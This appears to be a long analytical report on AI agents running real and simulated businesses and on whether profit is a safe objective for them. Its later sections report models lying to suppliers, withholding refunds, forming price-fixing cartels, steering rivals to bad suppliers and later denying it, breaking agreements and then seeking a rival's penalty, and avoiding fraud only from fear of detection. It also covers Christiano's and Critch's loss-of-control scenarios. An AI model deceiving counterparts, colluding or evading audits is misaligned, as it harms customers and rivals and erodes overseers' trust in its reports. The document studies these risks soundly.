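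Luna chose the products and prices. It charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally costs $25, and bought many other products from Amazon, where customers could have ordered them directly. It also approved every request for time off, including some last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop, which costs about $250 a day in rent even when closed.

Those decisions suggest that Luna was a poor manager, but they don't show how much of the loss it caused. Andon Labs would have to give a person the same budget and a similar shop to measure that. The accounts also combine more than one model's decisions, because Luna was running in July on Claude Fable 5, which came out after the shop opened.

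### The dismissal of a late employee

Luna's first dismissal drew more attention than its prices. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Andon Labs then prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. World Journal mentions other complaints, including that the employee had taken the company credit card home and thrown away good products.

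Luna made the recommendation, but Andon Labs raised the question and told it where to look for the answer. This makes the case weak evidence that an agent would dismiss someone on its own initiative, and even weaker evidence that a profit instruction makes an agent ruthless. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs thinks a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

Luna's leniency does not look like a considered choice, because Luna had set a stricter policy and forgotten it. In July, an employee who had warned of a half-hour delay opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". Leniency can still be good for business, since finding a new employee takes time, and Petersson told the New York Times that happy workers may be one of the most important ingredients of success.

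Luna also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel, and Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. The shop's accounts would have included the cost of a fine or lawsuit, but they probably omit the staff time spent preventing one.

### The Stockholm café and food that spoils

Andon Labs also has an agent running a café in Stockholm, where rotten tomatoes have been one of the difficulties. Suppose a café buys ingredients for 50 sandwiches at $3 each and sells 30 sandwiches at $7 each. It takes in $210 and spends $150, so it makes $60 if it has to throw the rest away. A shop that did the same with canned drinks would still have 20 cans worth $3 each, so it would make $120.

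If an agent orders too many books or candles, the mistake may not show up in its profit for months, but at a café it shows up within days. A café's profit is therefore a faster guide to how well an agent orders stock. Comparing profits can't show whether the café's agent is better than Luna, because the two work in different countries, sell different things and pay different rents.

### Make Me a Million-Bench

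In Make Me a Million-Bench, Andon Labs lets models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. It resembles the test Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023, but with much less money. According to a machine-written summary of Andon Labs' results from early December 2026, each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours. The summary names GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 among the models.

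Andon Labs lists fifteen businesses, five for a model from each of three companies:

| Developer of the model | Businesses with a sale | Total sales | Combined loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 of 5 | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Anthropic | 4 of 5 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Google | 1 of 5 | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses lost money. The smallest loss was $18, at Exhibit Volume, and the largest was $503, at Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales. OpenAI's Astra did best by profit, but an agent that did nothing for 77 hours would have done better. The summary attributes Astra's small losses to its avoiding advertising.

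Sales may be a better early sign of ability than profit. If the OpenAI and Anthropic models had been equally good at finding customers, all four businesses that made a sale would have belonged to the same model only about one time in 21. So Fable's lead over Astra in sales probably isn't just luck. But Fable's five businesses lost $1,013 in total. The summary gives their revenue as $698, so they must have spent $1,711, or about $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63.

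Some of that spending may have gone on websites and designs that would keep bringing in customers, so Fable might have done better over a longer period. It might also have done worse, because Santa Picked Up, which made four of the sales, sounds like a Christmas business and would probably have few customers in January. Andon Labs' page also links to all fifteen businesses, so people who read about the benchmark can become customers. With only twelve sales in total, purchases by a few readers could change which model appears to be best at selling.

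These results are far below the large simulated profit that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of OpenAI's model, made on Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2. That benchmark hardly tests whether an agent can find customers, as it must for a new website, because the simulated vending machine has them from the start as long as it has stock at a reasonable price.

Another company, Bottleneck Labs, had similar results in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had no revenue. Several had sent strangers spam or invoices for work the agents hadn't done. Almost all had spent most of the time idle, and one waited for more than 40 hours without a break.

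Bottleneck Labs had earlier given GPT-5.6 Sol an iPhone app with 61 users. According to Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent's balance fell from $350 to $250.50 in 24 hours, and it earned no new revenue. But its instruction was to grow the business, not to make a profit, and it ended the day with 66 users. If the agent was responsible for all five new users, each one cost about $20.

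None of these agents showed that it could find paying customers profitably within three days. That is a shortcoming, but many good businesses also lose money in their first three days, so the results are weak evidence about what the same agents could build in a year.

### Costs missing from the accounts

The Bottleneck Labs app lost $99.50 in cash, but the company puts the total loss at $447, presumably because that figure includes the cost of running the model. In its trial of seven agents, Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on everything else. Computing therefore cost about $400 per agent, more than the $300 each agent had available to invest. One business in Make Me a Million-Bench lost only $18 in 77 hours, so someone else was almost certainly paying for its model.

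At Andon Market, the AI bill paid to Anthropic was about as large as the shop's sales. Cheaper models alone would not make the shop profitable. A 90% cut in the bill would save about $3,600 a month, less than half of the shop's rent.

Human labour is harder to count. Agents in the office shops paid a fee when Andon Labs restocked the shelves, but its staff also read almost every customer conversation and handled refunds by hand. If the seven machines in the safety report kept 30% of their $14,000 in sales after paying for the goods, the remaining $4,200 would pay for 105 hours of supervision at $40 an hour, or 15 hours per machine over the whole trial. Some of the supervision was research that an ordinary owner wouldn't need, but an owner using the same agent would still have to pay someone to stop it from selling a truck for $1.

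The customers distorted the office shops' earnings in both directions. People who work at AI companies may buy a tungsten cube because an AI is selling it, and forgive a late delivery that would annoy other customers. They are also much more likely to put effort into getting one for free. Nobody has measured which effect was larger, so it isn't clear whether the shops would have earned more or less elsewhere.

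Press coverage probably increases sales too, although it has not brought many customers to Andon Market. The publicity is more valuable to Andon Labs than to the shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing Andon Labs. The company's founders told Observer that they want to find out what AI agents can handle in the real world and use the results to improve their tests. The shop could serve both purposes. If the attention is worth more than $40,000 to Andon Labs, a shop that loses $40,000 is still a good investment for the company.

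Andon Labs also has something to sell. According to Slashdot, the company announced in September 2026 that it was opening up its platform. Andon Labs and Anthropic also choose which incidents to publish. Both have described plenty of failures, so they are unlikely to be hiding the losses. But strange incidents, such as an agent claiming to wear a blazer, attract more readers than routine sales, so the published incidents are probably stranger than the agents' usual behaviour.

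Finally, most of these trials had only one shop for each set-up, so it's unclear whether Luna's shop failed because of its street, its products or its manager. Opening twenty more shops would be expensive, but comparing models on single decisions would not be. Andon Labs replayed the same dismissal scenario with seven models, and it could do the same with the $100 offer for Irn-Bru or the price of the Rhodes book. However, a replay would not test whether a model could remember its own attendance policy for several months, which Luna failed to do.

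## The argument that profit rewards harm and manipulation as well as value

Most of the real shops in the previous section lost money, but even an agent that made a steady profit could leave people worse off overall. Profit measures only what the seller gains, while a sale also affects the buyer and sometimes people who had no part in it.

The social value of a sale is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, measured in money. Suppose a customer would pay up to $3 for a cup of lemonade that a shop makes for $1 and sells for $2. The drink is worth $1 more to her than she paid, and the shop also gains $1. If the sale affects nobody else, its social value is $2. Charging her $2.50 would move 50 cents from her to the shop and leave the total unchanged.

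### Four ways to earn another $100

Suppose the shop sells 500 cups a month at these prices and makes a profit of $500 before rent. It could raise that to $600 in at least four ways.

It could waste less fruit and sugar, which would cut the cost of each cup by 20 cents. Customers would get the same drink at the same price, so society would gain the full $100.

It could refuse refunds to 50 customers who bought sour lemonade. The shop would keep $100 that it owed them, and the total would not change.

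It could agree with the rival shop across the street that both will charge $2.50. Each shop's sales would fall from 500 cups to 400, but its profit would rise to 400 × $1.50 = $600. The 400 remaining customers would each pay 50 cents more, or $200 in total. The 100 who stopped buying valued a cup at between $2 and $2.50, so they would lose about 25 cents each, or $25. The rival would also gain $100, and its customers would also lose $225.

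Finally, it could stop paying a waste collector $100 a month and dump its rubbish in the alley, which would cost the neighbours $150 in cleaning and pest control.

| How the shop earns the $100 | Shop | Its customers | Everyone else | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wastes less fruit and sugar | +$100 | 0 | 0 | +$100 |
| Withholds refunds | +$100 | −$100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixes prices with its rival | +$100 | −$225 | −$125 | −$250 |
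| Dumps its waste | +$100 | 0 | −$150 | −$50 |

These shops all get the same profit score. That may not matter much to an evaluator who only wants to measure an agent's capability, since running a successful cartel takes some ability. It matters more if profit is the training reward, because training would then reinforce dumping waste as strongly as saving fruit.

Profit also leaves out benefits that the seller can't charge for, such as those of basic research.

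Nobody disputes that a shop can sometimes make money by cheating. The broader argument is that agents trained to make a profit would do a great deal of it as they became more capable:

1. Profit leaves out effects that nobody pays the seller for.
2. Buyers pay for what they believe they are getting, so misleading them can be profitable.
3. A more capable agent will find more of these opportunities.
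4. Law, competition and reputation will not keep pace.

Economists have long studied unpriced effects and misled buyers, and human shopkeepers provide plenty of examples. The claims about capable agents and slow institutions are predictions and are harder to defend.

### Costs that fall outside the price

The neighbours' $150 is an externality. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that governments could correct such costs with taxes. In 1960 Ronald Coase pointed out that the people involved could sometimes solve the problem themselves. If the neighbours paid the shop $120 a month to keep using the waste collector, the shop would be $20 better off than if it dumped its rubbish, and the neighbours would be $30 better off. But this is much harder to arrange if the damage is $1 for each of 150 households, because nobody has much reason to organise the payment and each household can hope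 that the others will pay.

Under the price agreement, by contrast, most of what customers lose goes to the two shops. The net loss comes from the 100 people at each shop who stop buying. Each of them valued a drink at about $2.25, and it would have cost $1 to make, so the loss at each shop is $1.25 × 100 = $125. Competition normally prevents this, because a shop that raised its price alone would lose customers to its rival.

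In *Antitrust as Corporate Governance*, the legal scholar Ramsi Woodcock takes this reasoning unusually far, arguing that American competition law should require companies to aim for zero profit by charging the lowest possible prices for the best products. On that view, an agent that maximised profit would be doing almost the opposite of what the law should require.

The best-known defence of profit as a goal accepts that it needs limits. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) argued that a company's manager works for its owners, who usually want to make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". In his view, a manager who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires, and more than is good for the company, is in effect taxing the owners, customers or workers and deciding how to spend the proceeds. He objected that nobody elected the manager to do that, and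 that skill at running a company doesn't make someone an expert on social problems.

In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is the social responsibility of business?* (2005), he said more briefly that maximising profit is an end from the private point of view but a means from the social one.

Friedman's rules would forbid most of the ways to earn $100 in the table. He required "open and free competition without deception or fraud", which excludes the price agreement and, if the shop has promised refunds, withholding them. His rules also exclude dumping the waste if law or custom forbids it. Friedman was therefore defending profit within limits that a bare profit score does not include. An agent's instructions can add these limits, and a language model has learned from its training text roughly what customers and neighbours consider decent. But a training program that receives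 only the monthly profit cannot take these limits into account.

His objection to unelected managers also applies to AI agents that pursue their own idea of the public good. If the shop's agent gave $100 of the owner's money to a good cause every month, the owner could fairly complain. The complaint would be more serious if the same model did this in thousands of shops.

### Owners who want more than money

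In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept that companies should usually serve their shareholders, but deny that this means maximising profit or the share price. They note that people who own shares also buy electric cars and free-range chicken. Someone who would give up $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage might want her company to do the same.

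Friedman could reply that the company should earn as much as it can and let a shareholder who dislikes pollution spend her share on reducing it. Hart and Zingales agree when owners can undo the damage for less than the extra profit. Suppose a lemonade shop makes an extra $100 by dumping its waste in an alley instead of using a waste collector. If cleaning the alley costs $80, the shop could dump the waste, pay for the cleaning and keep $20. If cleaning costs $150, the extra profit doesn't cover it, and the shop should keep using the collector. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings might achieve more by stopping the sales than by giving the profits to gun-control groups.

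They describe the choice with a simple model. A company can act cleanly and earn π(clean), or act dirtily, earn π(dirty) and cause damage d. A shareholder gives the damage a weight λ, where 0 means that she ignores it and 1 means that she counts it as fully as her own money. She votes for the clean action if

π(clean) > π(dirty) − λd.

For the lemonade shop, this is 500 > 600 − 150λ, or λ > 2/3. An owner who counts a neighbour's dollar as worth at least 70 cents of her own would pay for the waste collector. Training an agent on profit alone sets λ to zero, regardless of the owner's views.

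The model also assumes that people apply this weight only to decisions they feel responsible for. Someone who would vote against dumping might still pay full price for shares in a company that already does it, so dumping would not lower the share price. If people think this way, using an agent could weaken one of the restraints on a business. For example, an owner who sees only the agent's monthly profit may never have to decide whether to cancel the waste collector, as she would if she did her own bookkeeping.

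Hart and Zingales worry that managers could use ethical goals to disguise serving themselves, and they propose shareholder votes on company policy as a better guide to what owners want. There is some evidence that owners want more than money. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may lower a company's market value.

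Friedman prefers to leave externalities to governments. Hart and Zingales have less confidence in the political process and point out that some goals are hard to put into law. A regulator can limit how much waste a shop leaves in an alley, but would struggle to write a rule requiring the shop to treat its workers with dignity.

### What buyers believe

Friedman's case for markets relies on voluntary trade, in which everyone involved benefits or can stay out. That is a good reason to expect sales to create value when buyers know what they are getting. But customers usually pay before they can judge a product, as in the earlier cake example.

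Suppose the lemonade shop falsely claims that its drink prevents colds, and raises the price to $5. A customer who values plain lemonade at $3 buys a cup. The shop gains $4 and she loses $2, so the sale still creates $2 of social value, but the shop gets all of it plus $2 of her money. Another customer, who values plain lemonade at only 50 cents, buys a cup for his health. The shop gains $4 and he loses $4.50, so his purchase reduces social value by 50 cents.

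The shop could also attract customers by using better fruit. If better fruit costs 40 cents a cup and a false health claim costs 5 cents, the claim is the cheaper way to raise sales until customers learn to ignore it. Customers can taste better fruit immediately, but they may never find out whether the drink prevented a cold.

George Akerlof and Robert Shiller developed a general theory of this in *Phishing for Phools* (2015), arguing that competition can both lower prices and spread manipulation. They compared markets to supermarket checkouts, where a much shorter queue soon fills up because shoppers join whichever looks shortest. Businesses similarly look for unusually profitable opportunities, and some of these exist because customers are misinformed or give in to impulses they later regret. If one shop refuses to make a false health claim, a less scrupulous rival can make it and take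 its customers.

Akerlof and Shiller recognised how much free markets had done for living standards, and they did not conclude that most trade is manipulation. Their theory predicts that someone will usually use profitable ways of misleading people, but it doesn't predict how common those opportunities are. That depends on what people buy and how well they can judge it.

### Regular customers and tourists

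The usual reply is that cheating drives customers away. Suppose a regular customer would buy ten cups a month for another year, and the shop earns $1 on each. If refusing her a $2 refund gives the shop a 50% chance of losing her, the expected cost is 0.5 × $120 = $60, so even a shopkeeper who thinks only about profit should give her the refund.

But if a tourist will never return, refusing his refund saves the shop $2 and costs it nothing unless he leaves a bad review. If the shop can't tell tourists from regulars, it still makes more money by refunding everyone as long as more than one in 30 complaining customers is a regular, because losing those regulars would cost more than refusing refunds would save.

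This protection weakens if an agent can tell regulars from tourists. It could use purchase records to refund regulars but not tourists, which would earn more than treating everyone honestly. To do this, the agent would only need to be better than a busy human at predicting which customers will come back.

The prospect of repeat custom also deters cheating less when the agent's score depends on a fixed closing date. Sales after that date don't count towards the score, which is also why such an agent stops restocking. In the last few weeks, it has almost as much reason to cheat a regular customer as to cheat a tourist.

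### Jobs that the score leaves out

An agent can also do harm without deceiving anyone, by neglecting work that doesn't affect its score. The management scholar Steven Kerr described this problem in 1975 in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was universities, which hope that professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom turned this into a formal theory in 1991. In their model, employees divide their attention among tasks, some easier to measure than others. Teachers who are paid for their pupils' test scores, for example, have a reason to spend more time on the test and less on curiosity or creative work. Raising the bonus makes this worse. When the unmeasured work is important enough, a fixed salary can be better than any bonus, even though it gives teachers no financial reason to work harder.

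George Baker's 1992 paper on incentive contracts adds that a measure such as profit is a good reward only if the things an agent can do to raise it also raise the value the agent's owner wants. It isn't enough for the two to rise and fall together. A lemonade shop's profits and its customers' happiness might both rise every summer because of the weather, but that doesn't show whether pressuring customers to buy a second cup makes them happier.

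A simplified version of Baker's model shows how a useful reward can become harmful when it is too strong. Suppose an agent puts effort a into making better lemonade and effort m into pressuring customers. Each unit of either adds $100 to profit before the cost of the effort. A unit of effort on the lemonade also adds $100 to social value, but a unit on pressure reduces it by $50. The effort costs 50a² + 50m² dollars, which for an AI agent might be spending on computing.

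If the owner pays the agent k dollars for every dollar of profit, and the agent bears the cost of its effort, it maximises

100k(a + m) − 50a² − 50m².

The best choice is a = m = k, so the agent puts equal effort into better lemonade and into pressure. Social value after the cost of effort is then

100k − 50k − 100k² = 50k − 100k².

When the agent receives no share of the profit (k = 0), it does nothing and the social value is zero. Social value peaks at $6.25 when k = 0.25 and falls back to zero at k = 0.5. When the agent keeps all the profit (k = 1), society loses $50.

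An owner can weaken a human manager's incentives by paying mostly salary, but this has no exact equivalent for an agent that learns only from profit. Halving all of the agent's rewards doesn't change which strategy has the highest reward, so it would still have reason to prefer the same tricks. Reducing the profit reward helps only when training also rewards something else or penalises bad behaviour.

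### What a stronger search finds

Profit has always been an imperfect measure of value, yet people have built useful businesses by pursuing it. The case against using it as an objective for capable AI depends on profit becoming a worse measure as agents search harder for ways to increase it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this form of Goodhart's law overoptimisation.

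Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied this idea to the whole economy in *What failure looks like* (2019). He observed that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants is much harder, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help succeeded. Machine learning can test far more messages than a human campaign could, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are quick to measure and goals that are not.

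Profit is one of his examples. He thought companies using AI to raise profits would at first serve their customers better, but that most of the gains would eventually come from manipulating customers, influencing regulators, extortion and theft. People would notice some of this and correct the measures. As the economy became more complicated, though, they would need AI to make the corrections too, and would have to judge that AI by something they could measure.

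An agent that tries more strategies is more likely to find a harmful one that is profitable. Suppose one business strategy in a thousand earns a large profit by harming people in a way nobody has noticed. An agent that tries ten strategies at random has about a 1% chance of finding one, while an agent that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance. But the second agent will also find better honest strategies, so whether it does harm depends on whether the best harmful strategy is more profitable than the best honest one.

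Either result is plausible. The lemonade shop can't save more than the $500 a month it spends making drinks, and an agent that has already removed most of the waste may find fraud more profitable than further savings. But the agent could also invent a drink that people prefer, which might earn far more than withholding a few refunds. Christiano's prediction holds only if honest ways to raise profit run out, or at least become harder to find, before harmful ones do. He explains plausibly how that could happen, but doesn't estimate how likely it is in any particular industry.

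In the tests described earlier, obvious shortcuts did worse than sensible management in Business Arena, but some language models lied and fixed prices in other simulations. Neither result shows which kind of strategy would do better after a much longer search.

Christiano had a separate worry, similar to Byrnes's concern about agents that behave well only until nobody can switch them off. An agent might want to gain influence rather than serve its owner, and earning money honestly could be the best way to do that while its owner is watching. One of Christiano's examples is an automated company that eventually takes the money and runs. Training on profit would be especially poor at ruling out such agents, because an agent that wants influence has its own reasons to become rich.

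Christiano described these outcomes as what might happen if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their users intend. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that the world would stay in an intermediate state for long. If AI systems were fairly trustworthy, he thought people would use them to build better ones and largely undo existing manipulation, such as the tricks social networks use to get clicks. If people had lost the ability to reverse such manipulation, he expected them to lose control almost completely.

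Their disagreement matters for profit-seeking agents because the abilities that let an agent mislead customers can also protect them. An agent that finds misleading health claims for a lemonade shop to use could also find such claims for a consumer group to expose. But somebody would have to pay for the consumer group's agent, and consumer protection is usually less profitable than sales.

### Fines, audits and delayed penalties

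Legal liability can make a business pay for some of the harm it causes. If the authorities catch one case of dumping in five, a fine of $750 would cost the lemonade shop an average of $150 a month, the same as the damage to its neighbours. Dumping saves only $100, so a shop run only for profit would keep paying the waste collector.

The fine deters dumping only while the chance of detection stays high enough. If a more capable agent finds times and places to dump that reduce the chance to one in 20, the same fine costs an average of $37.50 and dumping becomes profitable again. The fine would have to rise to $3,000 for its average cost to match the damage, and a small company might go bankrupt before paying it. Better cameras would help restore the earlier chance of detection, but whether fines keep working depends on whether enforcement improves as fast as the agents' ability to avoid it.

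Christiano explored this race in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In his story, people gradually stop understanding what automated factories and financial advisers do, and judge them by results instead. Early scandals include an adviser putting a client's money into a Ponzi scheme and a factory colluding with its auditors to report good results that no real revenue supports.

People solve these problems fairly easily. If an investment turns out to be fraudulent, they heavily penalize the AI responsible in training, so its successors learn to avoid frauds that people are likely to discover. Other systems check the auditors, and extra cameras make the evidence harder to tamper with. For a long time, the measures work and most people are better off.

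The penalties depend on someone eventually discovering the harm. As the systems become harder to understand, AI takes over the auditing, and people judge the AI auditors by whether any problems appear in their reports. In the end, the audits stop detecting harm, and no report shows that they have failed.

This argument is better than one that relies on people ignoring obvious fraud, because it leaves room for law and training to improve. It also depends on several things going badly. Christiano describes it as a story in which making AI safe is somewhat harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects. He thinks the situation would be much less frightening if AI improved slowly, mainly because people would have more time to solve the problems.

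The harm a lemonade shop might do is easy to recognise. A customer can tell that she didn't get her refund, and a neighbour can see rubbish in the alley. The argument is stronger for businesses whose harm is hard to recognise even when it is visible, such as those that sell complicated investments or medicines with slow side effects.

### Competition and the production web

Friedman expected a company that spent too much on good causes to lose customers and workers to less scrupulous rivals. He meant this as evidence that managers can't easily take on social responsibilities. The same competition could also hurt a company that declines to use a harmful but profitable strategy, or that takes the time to supervise its AI.

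*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a scenario in which companies begin using software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers let it take over most of their work. Businesses that keep people in charge are slower and fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, forming what Critch calls a production web, until they can operate without any human-run companies.

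At first, people receive many cheap goods and services. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because the test under competition law in the scenario is whether consumers are better off. In one version, governments demand more detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and grow rapidly. Other countries then do the same or fall behind. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

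Critch emphasises that no single company has to cause the disaster. Competition would still push the economy in the same direction if engineers lost their jobs before managers, or if banks adapted instead of disappearing. Correcting one company's AI would therefore not be enough if its rivals gained an advantage by not correcting theirs.

One difficulty is that the companies in the story loosely aim to maximise production, which their owners presumably don't want for its own sake. If each company's AI served its shareholders, it should warn them that they are about to run out of water. A defender of the scenario could answer that the shareholders had already told their AI to stop consulting them, because doing so made the company slower than its rivals. The shareholders of all the companies might prefer a slower economy but fail to agree on one.

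That answer holds only if supervision is expensive. Suppose two lemonade companies each make $500 a month, and checking their agents' decisions costs each company $5. A company that skips the checks gains only 1%, which its customers might barely notice. If the checks cost $300, the company that keeps them could lose its investors and eventually close. Critch's story is therefore more plausible in industries where checks are expensive, such as high-speed trading, than in a neighbourhood shop whose owner can quickly read the agent's plans.

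### Customers who no longer have the money

Even profit earned honestly measures what people will pay, which depends partly on how much money they have. A rich customer who would pay $10 for a drink counts more towards profit than a thirsty customer who has only $1. The definition of social value used for the lemonade shop has the same weakness because it adds up gains in dollars.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could become much more serious. The economy currently responds to ordinary people partly because it needs their work. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn money by working, and how they spend it influences what businesses make. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and strikes and boycotts would lose much of their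 power.

The economy might continue to grow while people's share of it shrank. In a mild version, people could still live comfortably on government payments or investments but have little say over what businesses produced. In an extreme version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy. An agent that earned a profit by serving other AI-run businesses would be following the market correctly, even if people got very little from it.

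Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI could follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, and that companies could use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them. This makes law, competition and reputation less independent checks than they appear. A company that harms its customers may have less to fear from all three if it can shape the law, buy its rivals and sell mainly to machines.

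Their forecast depends on AI replacing most human work and on governments failing to share the gains. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for combining gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment could cause a political backlash or a collapse in consumer spending, either of which might slow that progress. This would not necessarily be a better outcome, but it could give people a chance to change course while they still had some influence.

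### What human firms have already shown

Companies have pursued profit for centuries, often with more skill and money than any one customer has. Most of big companies' income still seems to come from selling things that customers continue to want, such as food, clothes and phones. If powerful profit-seekers always ended up mostly cheating people, these companies should already be doing so. This is probably the best evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts about profit-seeking AI agents.

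Corrections can also come slowly. Companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, despite early warnings that lead was poisonous. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021. The product was useful and profitable, and much of the harm fell on children who breathed the fumes.

Volkswagen deliberately cheated emissions tests by fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised a test and reduced pollution while it was running. Independent researchers who measured emissions on the road helped to expose the fraud in 2015, and it eventually cost the company more than $30 billion. The company was held liable, but only after years of extra pollution, and only because someone tested the cars in conditions the software didn't recognise as a test.

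AI agents could behave better or worse than these companies. Human employees sometimes report a fraud or refuse to carry it out, and they can go to prison for committing one. An agent can't go to prison, and it may refuse only if its training made it inclined to. But an agent's emails and purchases usually leave a complete record, whereas human managers can fix prices in person and write nothing down.

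Agents can also share mistakes. Suppose one model runs 10,000 lemonade shops and has learned to refuse refunds to tourists, which earns each shop an extra $100 a month. An investigator who found the practice in one shop would have good reason to check the others, and the model's developer could correct them all with one update. But the update would cost the shops $1 million a month in profit, so a developer that took a share of that profit would have a reason to delay it.

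## Deception and price-fixing by agents told to maximise profit

To find out how agents make their money in Vending-Bench 2 and its multi-agent Arena, Andon Labs reads their emails, notes and reasoning. Models often get prices wrong by mistake, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was still in the model's context or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule is cautious because it excludes cases where the real price has left the context and the model invents another without writing down why.

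### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Claude Opus 4.6 ran the machine alone five times in early 2026. Andon Labs, as quoted by 1 Smart Business Story, found that it "took concerning actions more often than prior models". In one run, it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it. According to Claude World, the model's review of the year listed avoiding refunds as a winning strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. If the savings were $300, they made up about 4% of the $7,518 that Opus 4.6 gained in an average run.

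Lying to suppliers could be worth much more. Opus 4.6 told one wholesaler that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". It had also been buying from others, but the wholesaler cut its prices by 40%. For the invented drink in the earlier sections, cutting the cost from $1 to 60 cents would raise the maximum daily profit from $10.21 to $14.01. But Opus 4.6 placed only one more order with that wholesaler, so it can't have benefited for long.

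In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, into a price-fixing cartel. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and Opus 4.6 wrote "My pricing coordination worked!", according to Futurism. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied doing so several simulated months later.

Andon Labs also objected to Opus 4.6 selling chocolate bars at a high mark-up to competitors that badly needed stock. This is harder to condemn than the false advice about suppliers, because the competitors could refuse the offer and might still come out ahead by accepting it. Those that followed the false advice couldn't make that choice because they didn't know what they were agreeing to.

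Opus 4.7 made more money alone than Opus 4.6 and behaved in much the same way. GPT-5.5 made about $3,400 less than Opus 4.7 when each ran alone, but it won when the two met in the Arena in April 2026. Distill Intelligence, summarising Andon Labs' account, reports that GPT-5.5 won without deception and that misconduct did not lead to better outcomes. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's chief executive, who had an obvious interest in publicising the result, shared it on social media. The result shows that a model can beat a dishonest rival without copying its dishonesty, but one pair of models isn't enough to show that honesty usually wins.

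Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels, and Andon Labs could find no deception by it, but it earned less. It also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had.

Those losses came from gullibility rather than honesty. An agent can stay honest and still check that a wholesaler exists before paying it. A post by an Andon Labs co-founder, listed by Backlist, notes that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 describes weak robustness against adversarial agents as one of the model's failings.

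The model's better conduct may also have been fragile. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes the model as "Scared of getting caught". An agent that avoids fraud for that reason may stop avoiding it once it believes nobody is checking.

Andon Labs judged Claude Fable 5, released in June, to be a step back towards the earlier models. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. These runs were in other simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, so they are weak evidence of how often Fable 5 fixed prices on Vending-Bench. Chance could also explain the difference, since two models equally inclined to form cartels would still differ by at least five runs about one time in ten.

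### Eleven broken agreements

In July 2026 Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on the same busy tourist street in six Arena games. In one price agreement that Inc. Russia describes, Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost $1.50 to buy. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the lower price the next day. Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, although Sol had broken it first.

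An agent can raise its profit for a day by breaking such an agreement. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day, all from the cheapest machine, and split their purchases equally when prices match. At $2.15, each agent sells 10 bottles and makes 10 × $0.65 = $6.50. An agent that cuts its price to $2.14 sells all 30 and makes 30 × $0.64 = $19.20, which is $12.70 more that day.

Whether breaking the agreement is profitable depends on how the other agents respond. If they also move to $2.14 and everyone stays there, each makes $6.40 a day. That is only 10 cents less than under the agreement, so the agent's gain from the day it broke the agreement covers 127 days of losses. If the others start a price war and everyone ends up at $1.60, each makes $1 a day. That is $5.50 less than under the agreement, so the agent's gain is gone by the third day.

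Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts are a better measure of how far a partner could trust each agent than of harm to customers. When an agent secretly undercuts a cartel, its customers pay less, so they would have been worse off if Opus 5 had kept all 11 agreements.

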